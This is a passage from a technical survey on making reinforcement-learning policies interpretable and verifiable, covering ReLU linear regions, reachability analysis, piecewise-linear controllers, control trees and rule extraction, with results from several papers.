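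The tree is easy to read for two units, but for a CartPole policy with two layers of 64 units, it has up to 2¹²⁸ leaves. Removing the branches that no state can reach would reduce this to about 11 million, by Hanin and Rolnick's estimate. Each test has four weights and a constant, so the tree would contain about 55 million numbers, compared with about 4,600 in the network.

Following a single path makes one decision of an ordinary tree easy to work out, but it doesn't help much here because the path has up to 128 tests, one for each hidden unit, and ends in a linear formula. Checking all the tests means repeating the network's calculation in a different order. Many of them may be redundant, and removing those shortens the explanation of that one action but doesn't make the whole tree readable.

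The tree is so much larger because a network reuses its weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, whose branches all share the same few weights. A tree written out in full has to repeat those weights on every branch. In the other direction, *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024) converts any oblique tree into an equivalent ReLU network with exactly as many trainable weights as the tree has coefficients, so a small tree always has a small equivalent network.

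*REALM* (2026) groups a network's linear regions into a few larger regimes, each close to linear, and fits one simple model to each. The resulting description is short enough to read, but it is an approximation, like any distilled model.

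## Exact explanations and safety checks from linear regions

An action depends only on the formula of the region that contains the current state, so explaining it does not require a list of all the regions. Woods and colleagues use that region to explain why a trained ReLU policy chose an action and why it did not choose a particular alternative. Checking whether an agent can ever reach a dangerous state requires many regions and a model of the environment.

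### Why this action?

The answer to "why" takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the state, record the activation pattern and write down one inequality for each hidden unit.
2. Add the inequalities that make the chosen action's score higher than the score of every other action.
3. Remove every inequality that follows from the rest.

Step 3 uses linear programs, which find the largest value that a weighted sum can take under a set of linear inequalities. It tests each inequality by leaving it out and computing how far a state that satisfies the others could violate it. If no such state violates it, the inequality is redundant.

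The two-unit policy from the previous section pushes a cart right if 1 − max(0, x + v) − max(0, v − x) is positive, where x is the cart's position and v its velocity. At (1.5, 0) it pushes left. The first unit is active there and the second is inactive, so x + v > 0 and v ≤ x. In this region, the policy pushes left only if x + v ≥ 1, which makes the condition x + v > 0 redundant. The explanation is "x + v is at least 1, and v is at most x".

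At (0.5, 0.2), where the policy pushes right, the explanation is 0 < x + v < 1 and v ≤ x, and none of these inequalities is redundant. Only x + v < 1 concerns the choice of action. The other two mark where the formula changes, and the policy still pushes right just beyond both lines. Woods and colleagues call such a list minimally complete, which is true of it as a description of the region but not as an explanation of the action. A reader who took x + v > 0 as a reason for pushing right would wrongly expect the policy to push left just below the line x + v = 0.

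They also suggest giving the range of each variable over the region, which is shorter. Here the ranges are x > 0 and v < 0.5. But these ranges also include the point (2, 0), where the policy pushes left, so this version is no longer exact.

### Why not that action?

To explain why the policy did not choose some other action, the algorithm first checks whether the policy chooses that action anywhere in the current region. At (0.5, 0.2), the action "push left" passes this check because the policy chooses it elsewhere in the right wedge. The algorithm then compares the two actions' scores. The policy did not push left because x + v is 0.7, which is less than 1.

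If the policy never chooses the other action in the current region, the algorithm tests every activation pattern that differs in one unit, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on. It stops at the first pattern whose region contains a state where the policy chooses the other action, and returns the inequalities of the units that differ.

At (0, −0.1), both units are off and the score is 1 throughout the region. Switching h₁ on leads to the right wedge, which contains states where the policy pushes left. The answer is therefore "because x + v is not above 0". This is misleading because raising x + v to 0.1 changes the formula but not the action. The answer also depends on which unit the algorithm tries first. Starting with h₂ gives "because v − x is not above 0".

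Flipping the fewest units does not always change the state the least. The boundaries of h₁ and h₂ meet at the origin, just above (0, −0.1). The nearest state where the policy pushes left is (0, 0.5), which is 0.6 away and has both units on. In the right wedge, which differs in only one unit, the nearest such state is (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.78 away. The algorithm stops at the right wedge without checking the closer state.

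### The length and cost of an explanation

Woods and colleagues note that each extra hidden unit adds an inequality and each extra input adds a coefficient to every inequality. They published code, but their paper reports no explanation lengths, running times or user tests. They acknowledge that the explanations are arguably unsatisfying to read and that users and regulators still need to judge them.

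For a network with one hidden layer, we can estimate how much removing redundant inequalities shortens an explanation. The other units' boundaries cut each unit's boundary into faces, and every face borders two regions. With 128 units and CartPole's four inputs, each boundary has up to 341,504 faces, and there are about 11 million regions, so a region has about eight faces on average. With HalfCheetah's 17 inputs, the average is about 34. At that average, the explanation of a single action would contain nearly 600 coefficients, even with every redundant inequality removed.

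A "why" explanation needs about one linear program per hidden unit, but a "why not" search can take far longer. For 128 units, there are 128 patterns that differ in one unit, 8,128 in two, 341,376 in three and 10.7 million in four. Many of these patterns have no region, but the algorithm must solve a linear program to rule each one out. In the worst case, it has to test all 2¹²⁸ patterns. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop early in practice, which is plausible for common actions, but they give no data.

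*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) instead guarantees the smallest input change that alters the decision. The method lists the regions of a ReLU classifier, splits each region wherever the decision changes inside it, and finds the nearest point among the pieces with a different decision. For the cart at (0, −0.1), this would give (0, 0.5). The method uses straight-line distance, so the answer depends on the variables' units.

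The full list is expensive even for small networks. Villani and colleagues used three layers of seven units and compared the full method with two shortcuts. These are their results on the Adult census data:

| Regions searched | Time | Average distance to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.5 s | 0.064 |
| Regions that contain data | 0.5 s | 0.064 |
| Regions found by random sampling near the input | 0.7 s | 0.507 |

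Searching only the regions that contain data gave the same average distance in less than a hundredth of the time, though without a guarantee. Random sampling did much worse, and on a set of loan data its answers were about 300 times as far away as the nearest ones. For a policy, the search could be limited to the regions visited in recorded play. This would also avoid answers that the agent could never encounter, a problem that *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024) addresses for classifiers. But it could miss a state just outside the recorded play, which may be the one a safety engineer most needs to know about.

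### Walking from region to region

An exact explanation of one action does not show where that action leads. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, follow the regions of a whole system through time. Their algorithm finds the regions as follows:

1. Start from one state and compute the inequalities of its region.
2. Remove the redundant ones with linear programs. The remaining inequalities are the region's faces.
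3. Cross each face and compute the activation pattern on the other side.
4. Repeat this for every new region until none are left in the part of the state space under study.

Unlike the "why not" search, this search doesn't check activation patterns that have no region, because every face of a region leads to an actual neighbouring region. If the computation stops early, the regions found so far are still usable.

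Crossing a face usually flips one unit, but it can flip several. For example, if a later unit computes h₃ = max(0, 2h₁), it is on exactly when h₁ is on, so crossing h₁'s boundary flips both. The number of flipped units between two regions is therefore not a reliable count of the boundaries between them. Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that determines which units flip.

Once the regions are known, four kinds of set describe how the system behaves:

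- The **forward reachable set** contains every state the system can be in after t steps from a given set of starting states. For one step, apply each region's formula to the starting states in that region.
- The **backward reachable set** contains every state from which the system will be in a target set after t steps. For one step, keep the states in each region whose formula gives a result in the target.
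- An **invariant region of attraction** is a set of states from which the system converges to a resting state without ever leaving the set.
- A **control invariant set** contains states from which some choice of allowed actions can keep the system inside the set forever.

To cover several time steps, Vincent and Schwager join copies of the network end to end. This works only if one ReLU network computes the next state from the current one, so the environment needs a ReLU model as well as the policy. In their examples, they train networks to approximate the equations of motion. Any guarantee then applies to the learned model, and it holds for the real machine only if the model's errors are too small to invalidate it.

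The formulas can be used to check whether a system is stable. Suppose the two-unit policy's score acts as a force on the cart, so that at each step x grows by 0.1v and v grows by 0.1 times the score. The cart can rest only where v and the score are both zero, which happens at x = 1 in the right wedge and at x = −1 in the left wedge. The sizes of the eigenvalues of each wedge's matrix determine whether small deviations from these points grow or shrink. At x = 1 both eigenvalues have size 0.95, so the cart settles there. At x = −1 they are 1.06 and 0.84, so almost any disturbance drives the cart away.

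To find a region of attraction, Vincent and Schwager first build a small set around a stable resting state, such that the system cannot leave the set once inside. They then compute the backward reachable sets of this small set, since every state that leads into it also converges to the resting state.

### An oscillator, a pendulum and an aircraft

They tested the method on three learned systems:

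| System | Hidden units | Regions | Time to list the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 40 | 248 | 2.5 seconds |
| Pendulum | 32 | 217 | 3 seconds |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,100 | 244,920 | 3 hours |

The paper's reported 15-fold speed-up comes from the oscillator, where a shortcut reduced the time to compute a 15-step region of attraction from 2,280 seconds to 157. The shortcut examines only the neighbours of regions already known to be in the backward reachable set. It misses no part of that set if the network has a continuous inverse, because the states that lead into a connected set are then connected too. A standard method that first looks for an invariant set ran for nine hours on the same system without finding one.

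In the pendulum example, Vincent and Schwager computed the states from which some choice of motor torques, rather than the torques of one particular policy, can keep the pendulum from ever passing through its lowest point. The motor can apply at most 5 newton-metres, about half the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The computation took 5.4 hours and produced 958 polytopes in three separate groups. From states in the middle group, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. From states in the outer groups, it can keep the pendulum on one side of the lowest point but cannot lift it upright.

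Only the aircraft example includes a learned policy in a closed loop. The policy steers a taxiing aircraft towards the centre of a runway, using images from a camera on the wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. One network generates the camera image from this state, a second is the policy, and a third predicts the next state. The three networks are joined to form one ReLU network.

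Vincent and Schwager found a stable resting state and worked backwards for 11 one-second steps, which gave a set of 28,715 polytopes from which the modelled aircraft converges to that state. The joined network has no continuous inverse, so the shortcut does not guarantee that the aircraft stays inside the set as it converges. The image model also leaves out shadows and other aircraft, because it uses only two numbers to determine what the camera sees.

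There are too many polytopes (28,715) to read one by one, but with two state variables a person can look at a plot of them. Having only two variables also keeps the count manageable. With four inputs and the same 1,100 units, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives about 60 billion regions.

### What an algorithm can decide

Even a single pass through a ReLU network is hard to check. The problem is to decide whether any input in one set produces an output in another, where both sets are described by linear inequalities. Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof. Given the right activation pattern, a linear program can quickly confirm that such an input exists, so the hard part is finding the pattern.

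In a closed loop with no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this for a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The system has one starting state, and the environment only returns the network's output as the next state.

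The proof makes the network imitate a simple computer with two counters and a program. Each line of the program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. The network's three inputs are the current line number p and the two counters, and its outputs are their values after one instruction. To apply the right instruction, the network needs a test that gives 1 when p equals a particular line number ℓ and 0 otherwise. A few ReLU units can compute it:

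max(0, max(0, p − ℓ + 1) − 2·max(0, p − ℓ))

Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the program's last line is then the same as deciding whether the program ever stops, which is undecidable. The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but keeping the values within a fixed range would not remove the difficulty, since Siegelmann and Sontag had already proved a similar result for networks whose units stay between 0 and 1.

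Korda (2021) proves in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that stability is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a linear system under a ReLU controller settles at zero from every starting state.

These results rule out a method that works for every system, but particular systems can still be checked. If the environment model is piecewise linear, an algorithm can answer any question about a fixed number of steps, given enough time. Schilling and Zimmermann show that for a class of environments that includes such models, checking one step, then two, and so on will eventually find a bad state if the system can reach one. If no bad state is reachable, the search may never end, so this procedure cannot prove that the system is safe.

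Korda's method searches for a quantity that decreases at every step. Finding one proves that the system settles, but if the search fails, the system may still settle. The method does not list the network's linear regions, and Korda demonstrates it on systems with up to 50 state variables and networks with several hundred units.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope describes many polytopes at once. Each point in it has the form

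c + Gξ + Hβ, where Aξ + Bβ = d

Each entry of ξ ranges from −1 to 1, while each entry of β is either −1 or 1. According to *Hybrid zonotopes*, a set with N entries in β is equivalent to a union of 2ᴺ convex polytopes. This representation suits ReLU networks because the graph of max(0, z) consists of two straight segments, and one entry of β can select between them. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, even when the number of regions grows exponentially.

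Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, used this to compute exact backward reachable sets for a known linear system with a ReLU controller. In one example, a controller with 15 hidden units steers an object by choosing its acceleration. Computing the sets of states that lead to an unsafe area within five steps took 0.05 seconds, and proving that those sets contained none of the starting states took another 0.64 seconds. Two approximate methods took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds and raised a false alarm.

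The short description delays the hard computation until the set is checked. The description of the five-step set has 85 binary variables, and to check whether the set contains a starting state, a solver must search for values of these variables that satisfy all the equations. In the worst case, the time this takes still grows exponentially.

Later work by Siefert, Bird and colleagues, *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023, journal version 2025), applies hybrid zonotopes to nonlinear systems by breaking their equations into simpler functions and approximating those. An engineer who knows the equations of motion can therefore use them without first training a network to imitate them, although the approximation introduces its own error. The memory needed grows only linearly with the number of time steps.

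Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend the approach to policies with memory and let the user limit the number of binary variables. To stay within the limit, they replace the two segments of some units with the triangle that encloses them, choosing the units by the triangle's area, which indicates how much error the replacement adds. The resulting set contains every state the modelled system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this set avoids the unsafe area, so does the modelled system, but an overlap may be a false alarm.

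## Policies made of a few linear controllers

An ordinary ReLU policy can use a new linear formula at almost every step, so an exact explanation of one action may be little help in explaining the next. Designers can avoid this by building the policy from a short, fixed list of linear controllers and a gating function, or gate, that selects which controller applies in each state. A person can study the list once and then follow a whole run as a sequence of controllers. How much they learn depends on whether the gate selects one controller or mixes several, and on whether they can read the gate as well.

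### Picking one controller or blending several

Akrour, Veiga and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, built an early policy of this kind. Ordinary state abstraction gives one action to all the states in a group, which is too coarse for a robot whose motors take continuous commands. They instead group states in which the same linear controller works well. Each decision consists of a controller c and an action a, with probability

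π(a, c | s) = π_gate(c | s) · π_c(a | s)

The gate is a neural network that gives each controller a probability of being chosen. The chosen controller computes a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, and adds random noise to explore. PPO needs only the probability of each decision, so it can train the gate and the controllers together.

Training can settle too early on a bad division of the states, and linear controllers are too simple to make up for that. Akrour and colleagues therefore make the gate choose at random part of the time and keep the noise in the actions above a minimum, then gradually lower both the share of random choices and the minimum. They also start the controllers with different constants, spread over the range of possible actions, so that each one specialises sooner.

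Policies with half as many controllers as action dimensions (roughly one dimension per motor) were enough to match PPO with an ordinary neural network on most of five simulated control tasks. The exception was Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, which needed at least six controllers. Using four times as many controllers as action dimensions usually slowed learning, possibly because each controller then had less data.

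During training, this gate chooses controllers at random, so the agent may use a different one when it returns to the same state. As exploration decreases, the probabilities in each state concentrate on a single controller, which makes the final policy easier to read than the policy during training.

A policy that blends its controllers' outputs is harder to read than one that picks a single controller at random. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.73 to a controller whose output is 0.9, and 0.27 to one whose output is −0.5. The blended policy outputs 0.52, which neither controller would produce. The weights also change with the state, so the coefficients that determine the action change too, even though there are only two controllers. Wabartha and Pineau make this criticism of soft decision trees, which average the actions of all their leaves.

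### The HyperCombinator

Wabartha and Pineau call their own architecture the HyperCombinator. It uses exactly one controller at every step, and the designer sets how many there are. It computes an action as follows:

1. A gate network turns the state into one score per controller.
2. A Gumbel-Softmax layer turns the scores into a list that has a 1 for the chosen controller and a 0 for each of the others.
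3. Multiplying this list by a table of coefficients retrieves the chosen controller's entry.
4. The policy multiplies these coefficients by the state, adds a constant, and squashes the result into the allowed range of actions.

Step 2 is hard to train. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. The Gumbel-Softmax layer first adds a random number g to each score z and computes

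p_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the probability that a controller has the highest score equals its softmax probability under the original scores, so training also uses controllers other than the one with the highest original score. The temperature τ controls how close the values of p are to 0 and 1.

The layer then uses the straight-through estimator: the policy computes its action from the hard choice, but training computes the gradient as if the policy had used p. If p is 0.73 and 0.27, the action comes from the first controller alone, while the gate's weights change as if the two had been blended. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the agent never takes a blended action. Wabartha and Pineau also switch the noise off whenever the agent acts, so between updates, the same state always leads to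 the same controller.

The gate can still collapse onto one controller, which turns the whole policy into a single linear formula. A higher temperature and a penalty on large weights in the gate's last layer help prevent this by keeping one score from dominating. Wabartha and Pineau also add a small bonus for the entropy of the gate's average choice over a batch of states. With eight controllers, this entropy is 0 if every state in the batch uses the same one, and ln 8 (about 2.08) if the batch uses all eight equally. Because the bonus depends on the average, it encourages variety across states without making the choice in any one state less definite.

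All the controllers share one constant for each action dimension, so they would give the same output if every state variable were zero. They differ only in how they respond to the variables. Sharing the constants limits what each controller can do but makes the controllers easier to compare.

In the Cheetah run task, eight controllers have 816 coefficients and six shared constants, while one run of an ordinary SAC policy involves roughly 100,000 numbers. But the HyperCombinator moves the complexity into its gate without reducing it. The gate has three layers of 1,024 units, with about 2.1 million weights, roughly twice as many as the whole SAC policy.

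### What the coefficients leave out

Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that a readable piecewise linear policy should have:

- The computation inside each controller is easy to understand.
- The choice of controller is easy to understand.
- The policy uses a single controller at every step, during training and afterwards.
- A reader can compare the chosen controller with the alternatives.
- Each controller applies to many similar states.
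- The explanation shows how each variable causally affects success at the task.

The HyperCombinator lacks two of these properties, because a neural network chooses the controller and because the coefficients do not measure causal influence. The coefficients miss any influence an input has through the choice of controller. Suppose a CartPole policy has one controller for balancing the pole and another for bringing the cart back from the edge, and the cart's position has a coefficient of zero in both. The network could still use the position to choose between them, and so the position could determine which way the agent pushes.

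The coefficients of a single controller can show how it acts. Wabartha and Pineau examined a policy with eight controllers for a version of CartPole in which the pole starts hanging down. The controller that does most of the balancing has a negative coefficient for the cart's velocity, so it pushes left when the cart is moving right. It also has a large positive coefficient for the cosine of the pole's angle. Wabartha and Pineau describe this cosine as about 0 when the pole is upright, so the angle must be measured from the horizontal, and a reader who assumed it was measured from the vertical would misread the formula. The cosine is therefore positive when the pole leans right, and the controller pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is falling.

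Two of the eight controllers were almost identical, and the policy switched to one of them only in the middle of a long stretch of using the other. The number of controllers can therefore overstate how many different things the policy does.

### Scores on simulated robots

Wabartha and Pineau trained the HyperCombinator with SAC on 23 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. They ran each task with ten random seeds for about a million steps. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the runs.

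| Policy | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 controllers | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 |
| 64 controllers | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Ordinary SAC network | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 |

Policies with eight linear controllers kept about 93% of the ordinary network's score. They came within 3% of it, or did better, in 57% of the tasks, and policies with 64 controllers did so in 78%. Using a readable policy therefore lowers the score only slightly in most tasks, and most of the loss comes from the rest.

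How the HyperCombinator compares with SAC can also depend on how long training lasts. In Cheetah run, both versions of the HyperCombinator led SAC for the first million steps and then fell behind. In two of three tasks with a simulated humanoid, they led from about one million to three million steps, but SAC matched or passed them by five million. Wabartha and Pineau attribute the early lead to reuse, since improving one controller helps in every state where the policy uses it.

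Adding controllers usually raised the return, up to a point. In Walker walk, four controllers were enough for an average return above 900 out of 1,000. The return rose with up to 128 controllers but dropped at 256, perhaps because the gate had too many options to learn to sequence.

The benefit to a reader is clearest in Cheetah run, where a plot of the active controller over time shows the policy using one controller for several steps, switching to another, and repeating the cycle as the robot runs. When Wabartha and Pineau replaced the agent's actions with random ones for 100 steps, the same cycle resumed afterwards. The HyperCombinator lost no more reward from this disturbance than SAC did, even though its output can jump when it switches controllers.

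### Learning in mazes

In the harder maze tasks, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal and received almost no reward along the way, so Wabartha and Pineau combined the HyperCombinator with RIS, an algorithm that trains the agent using intermediate goals. The agent learned all four mazes with 64 controllers, usually solved the U-shaped and S-shaped ones with 16, and usually solved only the U-shaped one with eight. Every version needed more practice than RIS with an ordinary network, and the failure rate was higher overall. A plausible reason is that the gate has to handle both the robot's gait and its route.

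In one successful run with eight controllers, the agent alternated between controllers 0 and 1 to walk straight and between 2 and 3 to turn. It began with the turning pair because the robot had started out facing the wrong way, as a video showed. The log of controllers made this part of the behaviour easy to follow.

### Control trees, where the gate is readable too

A decision tree can replace the opaque gate. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues call their version an Interpretable Continuous Control Tree. Each test compares one state variable with a threshold, as in the SCoBots trees, but each leaf holds a linear controller instead of a fixed action. The designer can limit how many variables each controller uses.

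They print a tree with eight leaves for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently between two flags. One path through it applies if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. The leaf at the end then sets the two engine commands:

- main engine: 2.1 · angle + 0.2
- side engines: 9.8 · angle − 0.5

At an angle of 0.1 radians, the commands are 0.41 and 0.48. The side command changes sign at 0.051 radians (about 3 degrees), so the side engines push the other way below this tilt. A person can check why the policy uses this leaf as easily as they can check the leaf's formula.

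Paleja and colleagues train the tree directly on reward with SAC. During training, each test has a weight for every state variable, but the policy uses only the variable with the largest absolute weight to make a yes-or-no decision. For example, with state (2, 3), weights (2, 1) and a threshold term of 1, the test keeps the first variable and computes 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the state goes left. A soft test would instead give the left branch a weight of 95%. As in the HyperCombinator, the policy acts on the hard decision while training uses the gradient of the soft one. The same method selects the variables in each leaf.

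Earlier methods trained a tree with soft tests and then converted them to hard ones. Paleja and colleagues show that this conversion can sharply lower a policy's score. Soft trees with linear controllers scored 1,000 in Inverted Pendulum, a version of pole balancing with continuous pushes, and 469.7 in Lane-Keeping, where the agent steers a car along a lane. After conversion, the trees were readable, but their scores fell to 84 and −39,826.

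Adding Gumbel noise to the control trees also lowered their scores. With two variables per controller, the score fell from 258.4 to 161.7 in Lunar Lander and from 458.5 to −560.6 in Lane-Keeping. The HyperCombinator learned with this noise only when the noise was kept out of the agent's actions.

### Results in driving and landing

Three of the six test tasks put one controlled car on a ring road or a figure-eight among simulated human drivers. The agent earns reward by keeping the average speed of all traffic close to a target. The table compares control trees with a neural network of more than 67,000 parameters and with an ordinary decision tree trained with DAgger to imitate that network. All figures are averages over five seeds.

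| Task | Control tree, 2 variables per controller | Control tree, all variables | Large network | Imitating tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 776.6 |
| Lunar Lander | 258.4 | 300.5 | 298.5 | 184.7 |
| Lane-Keeping | 458.5 | 476.6 | 478.2 | 395.2 |
| Single-Lane Ring | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.7 | 121.5 |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1,280.4 | 1,248.6 | 1,011.9 | 1,249.4 |
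| Figure-8 | 1,088.6 | 994.1 | 1,104.3 | 1,113.8 |

The control trees with two variables per controller have between 29 and 205 parameters. Limiting the variables reduced reward somewhat in landing and lane-keeping, but in the traffic tasks these trees did at least as well as trees that used all the variables. In Figure-8, the tree trained by imitation got the highest reward, although its leaves contain only fixed actions. Training a readable policy directly on reward is therefore not always better than distilling one.

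Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33%. This figure comes from Multi-Lane Ring and matches a comparison with the average of three networks of different sizes, two of which did poorly. The tree's lead over the best network, which had 3,266 parameters and scored 1,239.5, was about 3%. For readability, the size of the lead matters less than the fact that a policy with 205 parameters can perform as well as a much larger one.

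The printed Lunar Lander tree is especially easy to read because it uses one variable per command. Trees of this type averaged 190.1, just under the 200 points that count as a successful landing. Allowing more variables in each controller steadily raised the score of trees with eight leaves. Adding leaves to a tree with two variables per controller helped less. In this task, a few extra parameters would therefore help more in the controllers than in the tests.

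### Checking a control tree

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, state that engineers can verify in linear time the range of actions these trees can produce for a given range of states. An engineer might check, for example, whether a car's acceleration always stays below 5 m/s² when a person is within five metres.

This is easy for a tree because each test concerns one variable, so the states that reach a leaf form a box with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. To find the largest output of a linear formula over a box, we use the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one. For angles between −0.1 and 0.1 in the Lunar Lander leaf, the side command ranges from −1.48 to 0.48. Repeating this for every leaf gives the answer for the whole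 tree, and the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves, whereas the same question about a ReLU network is NP-complete.

The check covers only single actions, not their consequences. A car that keeps its acceleration below 5 m/s² near a person can still hit them, and ruling out a collision requires a reachability analysis like those described earlier.

The 2023 paper also tests the trees in simulations based on two real highways, I-94 in Michigan and I-280 in California, and on 14 small robot cars driving a figure-eight. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), an earlier paper on the same trees, acknowledges that a continuous output such as a steering angle may mean little to an ordinary user. It adds that large trees are hard for users to follow, although experts can still verify them and read individual parts.

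None of the six main tasks involves a robot with many joints. The HyperCombinator learned to control a running cheetah using eight controllers, but its gate could form boundaries of almost any shape. It is still unknown whether this design's small tree of single-variable tests could switch controllers well enough to make such a robot run.

### Fitting rules to a policy that already works

Another approach is to train an ordinary network first and then fit a few linear controllers to it. Wabartha and Pineau tried a simple version of this in Cheetah run. They trained student networks with 32 hidden units to copy a SAC policy on a million recorded states, and every student failed at the task. Adding states that the students themselves had reached did not help. They suggest that a small student fails because it makes mistakes in a few key states.

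Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, had more success with a method designed for policies with continuous actions. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy, group the visited states into clusters, and add noise around the cluster centres. Record the policy's action in each of the resulting states.
2. Search for a test, based on a weighted sum of variables, that splits these states in two so that separate linear formulas fit the actions on each side as closely as possible. Repeat the search on each side.
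3. Drop variables that barely improve the fit.
4. Merge neighbouring regions if a single formula fits them almost as well as two.
5. Refine the rules in a DAgger loop, adding only states in which their actions differ strongly from the policy's.

The clusters keep the most visited states from dominating the fit, and the noise covers states that the rules may reach through small errors. The tests in step 2 can follow slanted boundaries that a control tree would have to approximate with many single-variable tests, but each test is harder to read.

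For a version of MountainCar with continuous pushes, ORCAID produced two rules that performed as well as the original network. With x for position and v for velocity, the push is 0.8x + 0.4 if at least one of three conditions holds, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 otherwise. Because ORCAID scales its variables to run from 0 to 1, the first formula always gives a push to the right and the second always gives a push to the left. The three conditions therefore determine the direction of the push, which is the most important part of the policy, and the formulas determine only its strength.

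Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other ways of fitting rules or trees, on nine tasks ranging from MountainCar to the running robot HalfCheetah. Ordinary decision trees and a rule method called RuleFit did far worse overall, and sometimes earned less than 75% of the original policy's reward. Cubist, which combines single-variable tests with linear formulas, was the closest competitor. It earned similar reward in most tasks and possibly more in HalfCheetah, but its models were consistently larger. ORCAID's actions were usually the closest to the original policy's, though a smaller average error did not always bring more reward.

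The rules can also help find weaknesses in the original network. In Swimmer, a task in which a jointed robot moves through fluid, left and right are symmetrical, so a good policy should handle mirrored situations equally well. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues flipped some of the variables in a rule's condition and made the agent follow the rule whenever the flipped condition held. They found an improvement in 61% of the trials, and the largest gain was 4.2%. Flipping only some variables does not always give a true mirror image, so part of the benefit may come from trying many overrides and keeping the good ones.

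### When agreement and reward come apart

*ReShap* fits three kinds of simple model to policies with discrete actions. A decision tree gives an action in each leaf, logistic regression has one linear score per action, and linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. The experiments use the games MsPacman and RoadRunner and a version of Lunar Lander with four actions. These are the returns as percentages of what the original policy earned, for policies trained with PPO and with DQN, which learns action values:

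| Task and original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because the action numbers are only labels. In Lunar Lander, 0 means "do nothing", 1 "fire the left engine" and 2 "fire the main engine". If a state is halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine, the model predicts 1 and fires the left engine.

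Logistic regression avoids this problem. It is the simplest piecewise linear policy, with one set of formulas for all states. In Lunar Lander it has only 36 numbers, yet it kept 99.1% of the PPO policy's return. Before building a gate, designers should therefore check whether the task needs more than one region.

The last row shows that fidelity can be a misleading measure of performance. The tree chose the same action as the DQN policy in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward as the tree and almost twice as much as the DQN policy. Logistic regression was therefore a successful replacement for the DQN policy, although it explained that policy incorrectly in more than a quarter of states.

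### How people and language models rated readability

Most of these comparisons measure readability by parameter count, and few studies have asked people to read the policies. Paleja and colleagues report in their 2023 paper on control trees that 34 participants found the trees easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than neural networks. This is useful evidence that people can work with the trees, but neural networks are a weak baseline for readability. The result does not show whether linear controllers are easier to read than, say, a larger tree with fixed actions.

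Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models instead of people to rate the rules on 15 questions, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The models were not given information about how well the rules performed. In MountainCar, ORCAID's rules averaged 4.3 and an ordinary decision tree averaged 2.1. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the hardest tasks, the tree scored slightly higher. ORCAID's rules for HalfCheetah averaged 2.6 when compared with a tree and 3.5 when compared with Cubist, so a score seems to depend partly on the competing method. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check whether people would give similar ratings.

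*ReShap* includes a study in which 50 people received a decision tree and feature values from MsPacman, and had to work out the tree's action. The study tested no other kind of model, so it cannot show that trees are easier to read than other models. The four questions may also have been written for a different tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the path that the paper traces through the tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of about 20 or less.

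A neural network computes these 16 features from the screen, and none of them has a name. A participant can see that 6.81 is more than 0.81 and take the correct branch without knowing what feature 13 measures. A correct answer shows that the participant can follow the tree, but they may not know why Ms. Pac-Man turned left.

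## Combining the two designs in a control loop, and where they fail

Participants in the *ReShap* study could follow a rule without knowing what its inputs meant. A concept bottleneck would give those inputs names, so it makes sense to put a short linear formula on top of a concept predictor:

action = W_r · g(state) + b_r  in region r

The concept values also determine the region r. The door example had this form, with a single region.

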